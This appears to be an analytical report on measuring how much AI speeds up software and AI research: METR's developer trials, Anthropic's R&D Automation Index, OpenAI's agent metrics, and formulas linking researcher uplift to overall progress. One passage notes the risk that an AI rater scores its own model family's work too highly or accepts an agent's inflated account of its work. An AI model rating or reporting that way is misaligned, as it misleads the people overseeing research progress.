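The second trial had 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. According to METR (2026), they had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 repositories (collections of a project's code). As before, each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones.

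| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. The blogger TFD (2026) analysed the data METR released in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 6% speedup for the whole sample. Weighting METR's two results by their precision also gives a 6% speedup, with an interval of roughly −16% to +5% if METR's intervals are the usual 95% ones.

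METR doubts these numbers, which would mean that AI saved experienced developers very little time in late 2025. Based on its conversations with participants, it thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

### Developers who stayed away

METR had more trouble recruiting and keeping developers for its later trial than for its first. More developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even though METR paid them to work on tasks they chose themselves. The later trial therefore tends to miss the people who expect the most from AI.

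Taking part in a trial slows people down more as AI improves. If AI makes someone u times as fast and she has to do half of her tasks without it, her work takes (1 + u)/2 times as long as it would with AI throughout. That is 10% longer if u is 1.2, and 2.5 times as long if u is 4.

Anthropic's staff could lose even more time by working without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. If so, work that ordinarily takes them half a year would take more than three years without it. The figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews and may well be far too high, but someone who believes it may refuse to take part in a trial even if she is wrong.

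METR also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks so many developers stayed away mainly because they had come to expect more from AI, but that the lower pay probably contributed. The cut also makes the two trials harder to compare. The tools, the pay and most of the participants changed between them, so better tools may not explain the whole difference in results.

### Tasks that developers withheld

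Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR they did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours by hand. The first trial probably had some of this problem too, since one participant has said they held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI.

Withholding tasks lowers the estimate if AI helps more with the withheld tasks than with the rest. This seems likely, because developers in the first trial had some idea of which tasks AI would help with most. But developers might also withhold a task because it is tedious to do by hand, and AI may not save the most time on tedious tasks. On balance, METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on AI's effect on these developers' productivity.

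Counts of merged code and self-reported speedups usually err in the opposite direction from trials, so a trial can give a low result and a poll a high one even when the true uplift is the same.

### An example with ten tasks

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Seven would take two hours each without AI, and AI makes them 1.1 times as fast. The other three would take twenty hours each, and AI makes them ten times as fast. She submits only the seven short tasks.

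| | Time without AI | Time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven submitted tasks | 14 hours | 12.7 hours | 1.1 |
| Three withheld tasks | 60 hours | 6 hours | 10 |
| All ten tasks | 74 hours | 18.7 hours | 4.0 |

The trial gives a speedup of 1.1, but the speedup from AI across all ten tasks is about 4. Adding participants who withheld the same kinds of task would only narrow the confidence interval around 1.1, not correct the estimate.

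The share of work that goes missing matters more than the share of tasks. In this example, only three of the ten tasks are withheld, but they account for 81% of the hours without AI. METR is somewhat reassured because selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, but that could still remove much of the work.

Submitting all ten tasks would not be enough to recover the 4 either. Because METR's method averages logarithms and weights every task equally, it would give

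exp((7 × ln 1.1 + 3 × ln 10)/10) = 2.1.

This is the speedup of a typical task, whereas 4 is the speedup of the total. The two differ whenever AI helps more with long tasks than short ones, so a trial should report both.

Even the figure of 4 may overstate the gain in value, because it is a new-task uplift, which is the upper bound in METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026). Some developers in the trial said they now attempt different types of task. The research organisation Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own estimates of time saved, saying that without AI, engineers "would build less, or build differently".

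Suppose the developer would not have done the three long tasks by hand. What she gains from them depends on how much of her ordinary unaided work each one is worth:

| Value of each long task, in hours of ordinary work without AI | Value uplift |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 4.0 |

The lowest value is 2.2 hours. A long task takes her two hours with AI, and in that time she could do ordinary tasks that would have taken 2.2 hours by hand, so she would do better to skip a long task worth less than that. The highest value is 20 hours, at which she would have been just willing to do the task by hand. Based on the times alone, the trial's 1.1 could be the right value uplift, or it could be too low by a factor of almost four.

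### Estimating the missing part

TFD tried to work out how much selection might matter by comparing the tasks that developers did submit. Before each coin flip, developers estimated how long the task would take with and without AI. On tasks where they expected AI to save at least an hour, the speedup was 12%, compared with 5% on the others. The developer with the largest estimated gain had a speedup of 25%.

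TFD then assumed that half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing and that AI helped the missing half more. The steps are roughly as follows:

1. The difference between the two kinds of task is 7 percentage points. Adding this to the 6% for the whole sample gives 13% for the missing tasks, and the average of 6% and 13% is about 10%.
2. The same adjustment to the top developer's 25% gives 32%, and the average of 25% and 32% is about 29%.
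3. Averaging these two results gives about 20%.

If 20% means a fifth less time, the uplift is 1.25. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that produce a high estimate. For instance, its one-hour threshold gave a larger gap between the two kinds of task than other thresholds did, and its adjustment treats the best developer as representative of many missing ones.

The estimate could still be far too low, as TFD acknowledges that no analysis of the submitted tasks can truly correct for the missing ones. In the example above, all the submitted tasks have a speedup of 1.1, so nothing in the data would reveal the tenfold speedup on the rest. The reanalysis does show that the selection would have to be severe to hide a very large uplift, with developers keeping back tasks quite unlike the ones they submitted.

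### Problems after the coin flip

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. As a result, the finished tasks in the two groups may no longer be comparable. If developers give up on the tasks that take longest by hand, the average time without AI will be too short and the uplift will look too small. Unlike withheld tasks, abandoned tasks were recorded, because developers described them before the coin flip. METR can at least count them and compare their expected lengths with those of the finished tasks.

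Developers also often work on something else while an agent is running, and some found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Suppose someone runs two tasks side by side and finishes both after three hours. If she records three hours for each, the trial counts six hours of work instead of three, and her measured speedup is half of what it should be. If she records only the time she spent writing prompts and reading the results, she may leave out the time it takes to switch between tasks, and the speedup could look too large. METR (2026) notes in a February progress report that many developers now use agents to work on several tasks at once, so this problem is becoming more common.

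Finally, some developers said the quality of their finished work depended on whether they had used AI. For example, they wrote different amounts of tests or documentation. Completion times don't capture the gain when a task takes equally long but ends with better tests, or the extra work that may be needed later when a task is finished faster but with worse code. METR judged these last problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks.

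### Alternative designs

METR announced in February that it was changing the study and listed several possible directions. One was questionnaires, and METR has since published its survey of 349 technical workers. For its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR analysed internal data and interviewed employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

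The experimental alternatives each remove some of the faults of the late-2025 trial, at a price:

| Design | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trial | People only have to give up AI briefly | Long tasks don't fit, and pay may have to be higher |
| Fixed tasks | Participants can't withhold tasks | The answer depends on which tasks the organisers pick |
| Randomising by person | No one can withhold a single task, and overlapping tasks matter less | Some people lose AI entirely, and the trial needs many more of them |
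| Current AI on tasks with a known unaided time | No one has to work without AI now | The old times come from different people and go out of date |

**Short trials.** *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes two "focus days" at a company. On the first day, one group of developers worked without AI in the morning and with an agent in the afternoon, while the other group did the reverse, so afternoon tiredness did not affect only one condition. Over the two days, each developer did every type of task once with the agent and once without. The two tasks of each type were different but similarly difficult, so nobody could copy an earlier solution.

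There were too few developers to generalise from. The team lead also set a time limit for each task, and anyone who ran out of time had to move on. A format with three tasks in a morning can't include one that takes twenty hours by hand, so it leaves out the kind of work the developer in METR's trial was avoiding.

One randomised experiment with fixed tasks comes fairly close to machine learning research. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied how long it takes to reproduce a result from a published paper using the original code. Five evaluators made 50 attempts on 20 machine learning and social science papers, half by hand and half with the Codex agent running GPT-5.4, with at least one attempt of each kind per paper. Attempts by hand took 2.11 times as long, a statistically significant difference.

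This ratio is probably too low, because five of the 25 attempts by hand reached the three-hour limit and none of the attempts with the agent did. If those five had each taken six hours, the ratio would be about 2.4.

The ratio also compares the lengths of whole sessions, not the human work in them. The agent did everything after the initial setup without help in 19 of its 25 sessions. An evaluator who could do other work in the meantime would save far more than half of her time. However, Nadgir and colleagues had no verified answers to check the reproductions against, and all five evaluators were co-authors who knew what the experiment was testing. Reproducing one specified result, with an estimated computing time under 45 minutes, also involves none of the judgment needed to decide what to study.

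Trials that time fixed tasks can miss problems that appear after the timing ends. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) recruited 59 computer science students and gave them a second task that extended the code from the first. Those who used a coding agent were productive at first but understood their code less well, which made it harder to extend. Nadgir and colleagues likewise point out that their time measurements don't capture what someone learns about a paper's code and data by reproducing it by hand.

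**Randomising by person** lets people choose their tasks after they know whether they will have AI, so it can capture changes in the mix of work. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) reports on three experiments with a total of 4,867 developers. Those with access to an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, though results varied between the experiments. The assistant only suggested code completions, so the result is weak evidence about today's agents. The number of tasks is also a throughput metric, which doesn't adjust for their quality or value.

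Trials that randomise people instead of tasks need to be large because people differ in speed. Suppose that, on a logarithmic scale, developers' average task times have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a single developer's task times have a standard deviation of 0.8. With 57 developers doing 14 tasks each, randomising the tasks would give a margin of error of about 11%. Randomising the people would give about 28%, and reducing that to 11% would take around 370 developers. Refusals would also be a bigger problem, as METR notes, because a participant might have to work without AI on every task instead of half of them.

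**Tasks with a known unaided time.** Another proposal is to take tasks that people have already completed without AI under timed conditions, and have someone do them with the latest AI tools. If a task took people 20 hours before and now takes four, the speedup is 5. This method needs no new group working without AI. It is sometimes called "cyborg uplift" because it measures a person and an AI working together.

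This is fairly cheap. Fifty one-hour tasks, each done by three people using AI, take 150 hours and cost $22,500 at the rate METR paid in its first trial. If the tasks take ten hours by hand, a new group without AI would add 1,500 hours and $225,000.

The savings depend on old measurements, such as the human times METR collected for its tests of AI agents. The people timed then may have been more or less skilled than those timed now, and there is no random assignment to balance the two groups. A model's training data may include solutions to the old tasks. Current AI can also complete many of these tasks alone, which makes them of little use for measuring what a person adds. Collecting times for harder tasks would again require finding people who will work without AI.

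People are easier to recruit if they can work with last year's model than if they must work with no AI. METR used this approach to compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 on a fixed research task. Repeating the comparison for each new generation would give speedup ratios that could be multiplied together. If three successive models each made the same tasks 1.5 times as fast, the third would make them about 3.4 times as fast as the model before the first did. But the combined ratio wouldn't measure how much that earlier model helped compared with no AI, and by the end of the series researchers may spend little of their time on those tasks.

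## Measuring how much of the research AI carries out

Trials are hard to run when people refuse to work without AI. A company can avoid this problem by measuring how much of its research AI carries out, which requires only records of work as it happens. Anthropic published such a figure on 17 September 2026, eleven days after OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Neither claim is enough by itself to work out how much AI speeds up research.

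### Epoch's scale

Anthropic's figure relies on a scale from Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), which lists the tasks that make up research at an AI company. O*NET, the US catalogue of occupations, is too coarse for this. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch's list has over sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Epoch split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times.

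They then rated how far current AI automates each task:

| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, but a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
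| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and hopes others will find better ways to make them. The levels mainly describe who does the work, so a higher level doesn't always save more time. A task at level 2 may go twice as fast, while AI's work on a task at level 4 may need so much correction that it saves no time.

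### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's index is a prototype that applies this scale to the company's own work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records of what its staff do. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was rated "collaborates" or higher, and none was rated autonomous.

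Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Claude also collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work. That figure includes the 26%, so roughly two-thirds of the work is at exactly level 3. Consistent with this, METR's outside assessment found that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants rather than replacements, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*.

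Whether any work counts as autonomous depends partly on the definition. Mint describes Anthropic's level 5 as an AI that identifies a problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without any human involvement. Epoch's level 5 allows a little human involvement and applies to single tasks, which don't all include finding the problem or deploying the solution. Some work could therefore be autonomous under Epoch's definition but not under Anthropic's.

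### The same 26% with different speedups

Suppose a team has 100 tasks a week, which take 100 hours in total without AI. AI now leads 26 of the tasks, and people do the other 74 exactly as before. If the 26 tasks used to take a share p of the team's time, and people still spend a fraction h of that time supervising them, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of

1/((1 − p) + p·h).

The 26 tasks might have been half-hour chores, which took 13 hours in total, or three-hour pieces of work, which took 78. Supervision might take 80% of the old time or only 10%:

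| | Supervision takes 80% of the old time | Supervision takes 10% of the old time |
|---|---|---|
| Half-hour tasks (p = 0.13) | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| Three-hour tasks (p = 0.78) | 1.18 | 3.36 |

AI leads 26% of the tasks in all four cases, but the speedup ranges from almost nothing to more than threefold. The team would slow down if supervising a task took longer than doing it by hand.

The headline figure also leaves out time saved at lower levels, which could be larger. Suppose AI leads work that used to take people 26 of the 100 hours and cuts that time by 90%, saving about 23 hours. If it also collaborates on work that used to take 64 hours and cuts that time by half, it saves another 32 hours.

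Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic study in which agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. If people's working time shifted in the same proportions, the share left for other work fell from 90% to 78%, and AI would have had to make that work 1.15 times as productive to make up for the lost time.

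### How the index could mislead

**Weighting.** A percentage of "work" could be a percentage of tasks, hours or something else. In the case above with half-hour tasks and light supervision, AI leads 26% of the tasks, but those tasks took only 13% of the team's time before AI and take 1.5% now. The old hours are the most useful weights for estimating old-task uplift, although someone would have to estimate them. If the 26% were a share of old hours, the work AI leads could speed up the team by a factor of at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35.

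Research tasks change over time, so the measured trend depends on whether every month is rated against the same task list. Rating earlier months against a list from mid-2026 would leave out work that AI had already made unnecessary. For example, OpenAI says several of its teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

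Updating the list every month creates the opposite problem, because new tasks can raise the share without any existing work changing. Suppose AI leads one of a team's 100 tasks in February. By August, the team has added 34 small tasks that it does only because AI can lead them, and does everything else as before. AI now leads 35 of 134 tasks, so its share has risen from 1% to 26%. If the new tasks are Cadillac tasks, the team has gained very little.

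Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. A model might rate work by models in its own family too highly, or too readily accept an agent's account of what it achieved. The records could also cover AI work more fully than human work, since an agent's work leaves a full log but a conversation between two researchers may leave no record.

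A fairly small error rate would matter. If AI led 10% of the work, a rater who wrongly rated 18% of the rest as AI-led would report 26%. The February result limits how far this can explain the rise, because a rater with that error rate would have reported at least 18% then too. But the error rate may have grown since, because more of the work is probably now close to the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads", where raters are most likely to make mistakes.

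People could check this by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to host outside evaluators with access similar to that of its employees. Those evaluators would be well placed to do the check.

**Thresholds.** The index counts each task as either led by AI or not. Suppose 25 tasks take a quarter of a team's unaided time, and better models reduce people's share of the effort on them from 30% to 25%. If this is just enough for the rater to move all 25 from level 3 to level 4, the share of tasks that AI leads jumps from 1% to 26%, but the team becomes only 1.5% faster. Conversely, a model that halves the time people spend on every level 3 task would leave the share at 26% if people still direct the work closely.

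The rise from under 1% to 26% shows that agents do more of Anthropic's research from high-level requests than they did in February, but the size of the rise is poor evidence of how much faster the research became.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had such a system. It didn't set a pass mark, such as a minimum success rate on tasks of a given length. Its evidence consists of several indicators of how much its researchers use agents and how often the agents succeed.

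The best-known indicator is the ratio of agent hours to human hours. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, so agents supplied 76% of all the hours worked. Before June, total agent time had been below total human time. The ratio counts an hour of an agent's running time as equal to an hour of a person's work. An agent running around the clock therefore adds three agent-workdays a day, even if it achieves nothing. A faster model would do the same work in fewer hours and lower the ratio. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the 3.1 as the amount of work handed to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

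Anthropic has published a similar ratio. By August, the agents that its employees direct interactively were working six times as many hours as the people directing them, according to Business Today. If the agents' hours include the 80% of session time they spend waiting, they were active for about 1.2 hours per human hour.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch's six categories. It measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August all categories had grown, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the output. Token counts are a poor measure of importance, because a decision to abandon a research direction may take one sentence while the code for a routine experiment may take thousands of lines.

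Success rates come closer to measuring useful work. OpenAI had an AI agent classify researchers' sessions by outcome and by how long the task would have taken a person. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several ranges of task length. But a human had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and even eight hours is well short of the "few days" in the definition of an intern.

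An invented example shows how success and intervention rates affect speed. Researchers give agents 100 tasks that would each take six hours by hand. The agents complete 27 alone and 33 with help, and fail at the other 40. Setting up and checking each task takes a researcher 20 minutes, and each intervention takes an hour. The researchers then do the 40 failed tasks by hand. They spend 306 hours instead of 600, a speedup of just under 2. If the agents succeeded at 80 tasks and needed help with the same share of them, the speedup would be about 3. Agents can therefore need help often and still speed up the work substantially, provided the interventions are short and the agents rarely fail outright.

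Several things make the trend in success rates hard to interpret:

- OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Agents may do worse on these, since unclear goals make a task harder both to do and to grade.
- Researchers choose what to delegate. If they learn which tasks agents are good at, success rates rise even with the same model. If they respond to a better model by delegating harder tasks, the rates may hide the improvement.
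- The task lengths are estimates. Claude's estimates of unaided time tended to be too high in Anthropic's test, and if OpenAI's classifier has the same tendency, some "four-to-eight-hour" tasks are really shorter.

OpenAI cautions that its measurements are preliminary and that the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as they do. It expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

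### Measures from time sheets and accounts

Chan and colleagues propose four measures of the extent of automation that don't require anyone to rate what AI did: how researchers spend their time, how many researchers there are, how the company distributes its compute, and what share of research spending goes to capital instead of labour. Each would give information about speed only when combined with other data.

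**Researchers' time** is probably the most useful of the four. Given Anthropic's 45-fold rise in code, Kwa's model implies that researchers now spend about 4% of their time coding if their uplift is 3.7, 50% if it is 6.7 and 96% if it is 12.2. If the model's other assumptions hold, even a rough record of working hours could distinguish these cases. It would also show how much time researchers spend supervising agents, which is missing from the 26% example.

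**Headcount** would be informative if a company produced the same research with fewer people. But a company whose researchers become more productive may want more of them, and Anthropic's workforce has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024. The mix of new staff may be a better guide to which work AI is taking over. The share of junior people among Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to Business Today, which links the fall to AI doing more of the routine work. The share would fall by the same amount, though, if a company tripled its technical hiring and took on as many juniors as before.

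**The distribution of compute** would show how much goes to running agents, to experiments and to the final training of models. Running more agents leaves fewer chips for experiments. Greenblatt's formula implies that if a company moved 20% of its research compute from experiments to agents, the agents would have to raise effective labour by about 20% just to keep software progress at its old pace.

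Anthropic has published one such breakdown, for a sample week in July. Safety work received about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute for the AI-driven part. Business Today reports that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and compute an imperfect measure, because some safety research relies more on people. The figures suggest that safety makes up a larger share of AI-driven research than of other research, but they don't measure how fast either is progressing.

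Total compute use can also stay level while the research changes a lot. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the compute for one kind of training on them fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models used about 85% of the freed compute, so the total barely changed even though researchers had to switch to different experiments.

**Capital's share of spending** would rise if a company bought agents' work instead of hiring. OpenAI's median researcher, ranked by agent use, now uses more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth use more than $7,000. If a researcher costs $2,400 a day to employ (an invented figure), AI makes up 20% of the combined cost for someone using $600 of AI a day and about 74% for someone using $7,000.

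These shares show how heavily a company relies on AI, but they also depend on AI's price. If the price halved and the median researcher used the same amount of AI, its share would fall to 11%, even though she would be getting as much help as before. Capital's share of all research spending could also rise simply because the company bought more chips for large training runs.

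## From researcher output to the pace of AI progress

Even if a company knew its researcher uplift exactly, it would still have to work out how much faster its models improve as a result. A team that works twice as fast with the same chips has to run smaller experiments or wait in a longer queue, so doubling its output doesn't necessarily double its progress.

### Greenblatt's formula

In a post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt starts from a case where the answer seems clear. If everyone at a company worked X times as fast, and the company also had X times as much compute for experiments, research would go X times as fast. When the two inputs grow by different amounts, he uses the rough formula that Tadepalli and Kwa borrowed:

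software progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Each quantity is a multiple of its old level, and labour means serial researcher uplift. The exponents add up to 1, as the starting case requires.

Kwa applies this to the uplift of 2.83 that he infers from merged code. With compute unchanged, software progress becomes 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace of software progress would take an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5.

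Greenblatt adds a second step to allow for training compute. He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to software and one-third to larger training runs, which gives

research acceleration = 2/3 × software progress + 1/3.

An uplift of 2.83 then makes overall progress only 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 5.3. Greenblatt believes that doubling would require an uplift of about 8 under a more detailed model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

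He is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. They make a large difference:

| Exponent on labour | Research acceleration at an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift that doubles software progress | Uplift that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that uplift at Anthropic was about 1.55 when it announced Mythos Preview, far below the 4 that staff reported. With his central exponents, an uplift of 1.55 makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast.

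The formula also shows how much buying chips speeds up a company's research. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, which multiplies research input by 3^0.45, or 1.6, without any help from AI. If compute grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, software progress would be 5.1 times as fast, but AI would account for only a doubling. Greenblatt's formula gives the speed at one moment and doesn't account for the remaining problems getting harder, so the actual speedup would probably be smaller.

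### How well labour can replace compute

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, so enough extra labour can speed up research by any amount. If the two are harder to substitute, there is a ceiling. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights, the formula becomes

software progress = 1/(0.55/labour + 0.45/compute).

| Labour, with compute unchanged | Software progress, elasticity 1 | Software progress, elasticity 0.5 |
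|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 2.83 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 2.2 |

The two versions differ little at the uplifts that most estimates give today, so current data can hardly distinguish them, but they differ a lot at higher uplifts. With the lower elasticity, software progress can never exceed 2.2 times its old pace. By Greenblatt's second step, this limits research acceleration to 1.8, so AI labour alone could never double overall progress.

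In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments, so faster researchers do not speed up that progress in their model. They chose this assumption because they find it plausible and it simplifies the mathematics.

Algorithms have improved while compute was growing rapidly, which is consistent with compute playing an important role. Companies also devote most of their research compute to experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. But neither fact shows how much a faster research team could achieve with the same chips.

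In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a laboratory with the same total compute as today's but fewer researchers and less time. They argue that anyone who expects this laboratory to make much less algorithmic progress should expect a laboratory with many fast automated researchers to make much more.

This argument is weaker than it first appears. In the table, a company with a tenth of the labour falls to 17% of its old pace when the elasticity is 0.5, and to 28% when it is 1. Harder substitution therefore increases the slowdown from losing researchers, even though it reduces the speedup from adding them. Someone could accept that the slow laboratory would do badly and still believe that extra researchers can speed up progress only slightly.

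Another objection is that a ceiling of two or three times today's pace assumes that companies already have nearly as much research labour as their chips can use. That may be true, but a low elasticity doesn't establish it. One commenter imagines a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, who thinks at a tenth of the normal speed. Someone there could fit the same kind of curve and reach the absurd conclusion that billions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about fourfold.

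Direct estimates haven't settled the value of the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to infer it from how companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points to a basic weakness in the data on research inputs. Counts of papers miss ideas from other fields, while counts of a company's own staff and chips miss research done elsewhere.

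### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic has to take a position on this because of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AI can meet the policy's research threshold either by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by dramatically accelerating progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic describes the second as roughly compressing two years of progress into one in the system card for Mythos Preview.

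Anthropic wants to detect the early stages of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. It therefore counts only acceleration due to AI, since a company can also move faster by hiring people or buying chips. It expects doubling output per person to fall far short of doubling the pace of progress.

In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not met the threshold. According to the system card, as quoted by Kwa, the acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI and was mainly in engineering work rather than research judgment. The model had improved faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI-accelerated research. Anthropic also said it had become moderately less confident that the threshold was still some way off.

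Anthropic discloses that it based this judgment mainly on qualitative evidence. Its automated tests could no longer rule anything out. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the decision, relied on conversations with employees and on watching how research was going. The company also published examples of failures. In one, Mythos Preview wrote a tutorial on optimising code for AI chips, and the user found four factual errors. The user then asked for a triple-check, which turned up four more. Staff also said the model was weak at managing ambiguous week-long tasks.

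These are good reasons to think Mythos Preview could not replace researchers, but they are weaker evidence about the pace of progress. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could accelerate research through narrow abilities alone. It considers this unlikely because so much talent and compute already go into improving models, and it expects that such strong specialised abilities would be obvious. But under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 5.3 doubles the pace of progress even if the model replaces no researchers.

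Anthropic has disclosed much less about how it calculates the pace, and Kwa says its method is not public. The company said that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times what it observed. If the observed uplift was the 4 from its staff poll, doubling would take an uplift of 40. Greenblatt doubts this, and with his central exponents an uplift of 40 would make overall progress more than five times as fast. For 40 to give only a doubling, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25, below even his low value of 0.3. If Anthropic privately believed the true uplift was 2, doubling would take 20, which is close to what an exponent of 0.3 implies, but readers can't tell which assumption the company made.

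Greenblatt also objects to Anthropic's argument that even if AI had caused the faster improvement, earlier models would have been responsible, not Mythos Preview. Greenblatt considers this backwards, because if weaker models had already accelerated research, a stronger one should accelerate it more.

Anthropic's later judgments were similar until the autumn. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, released in May, concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. In July, Anthropic rated Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research, not close to replacing the company's researchers, and still below the threshold for acceleration. In early November, Anthropic warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold.

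### Looking for a bend in the capabilities index

The top-down test measures the progress of models instead of the output of researchers. If AI is speeding up research a lot, models should be improving faster than before. The usual measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anyone can plot the best score over time and look for an upward bend.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. This speedup began before coding agents such as Claude Code came out in 2025, so they can't have caused it. According to a summary on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, Denain and Barry found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

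Since then the rate of increase has been fairly steady. A September 2026 update from Epoch AI puts it at 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

If the pace had doubled for that whole period, the score would have reached about 182, so the index is good evidence against a sustained doubling of frontier progress since the summer of 2025. It is much less informative about recent months, because a doubling that began in June 2026 would have added fewer than 4 points by September, and research done in June may not reach a released model for some time. The difference between 14 and 16 means little, since an error of one point at each end could put the second figure anywhere between 14 and 17.5.

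The index also tracks the best model from any company, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns its own pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in the two months before Mythos Preview. But it also mentions leaked information that the model belongs to a new tier above Opus, so the model may simply have been larger. In that case, the jump may have been a one-off, with later models returning to a slower pace.

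Mythos Preview's size alone might explain the jump. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying training compute by 2.72 (the constant e) adds about 6.5 ECI points. One commenter infers from Mythos Preview's price that it is about five times as large as its predecessor. If Anthropic also used five times as much compute to train it, that would add 6.5 × ln 5, or about 10.5 points. At 15 points a year, this is about eight months of progress, enough to explain the whole jump without any help from AI researchers.

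The jump may also be smaller than it looked. Anthropic calculated its own scores, partly from internal benchmarks that it may have optimised for. The writer Ramez Naam used Claude to convert them to Epoch's public scale and got a less impressive result. The article's author had not verified this conversion but noticed that at least one older model's score didn't match the public figure.

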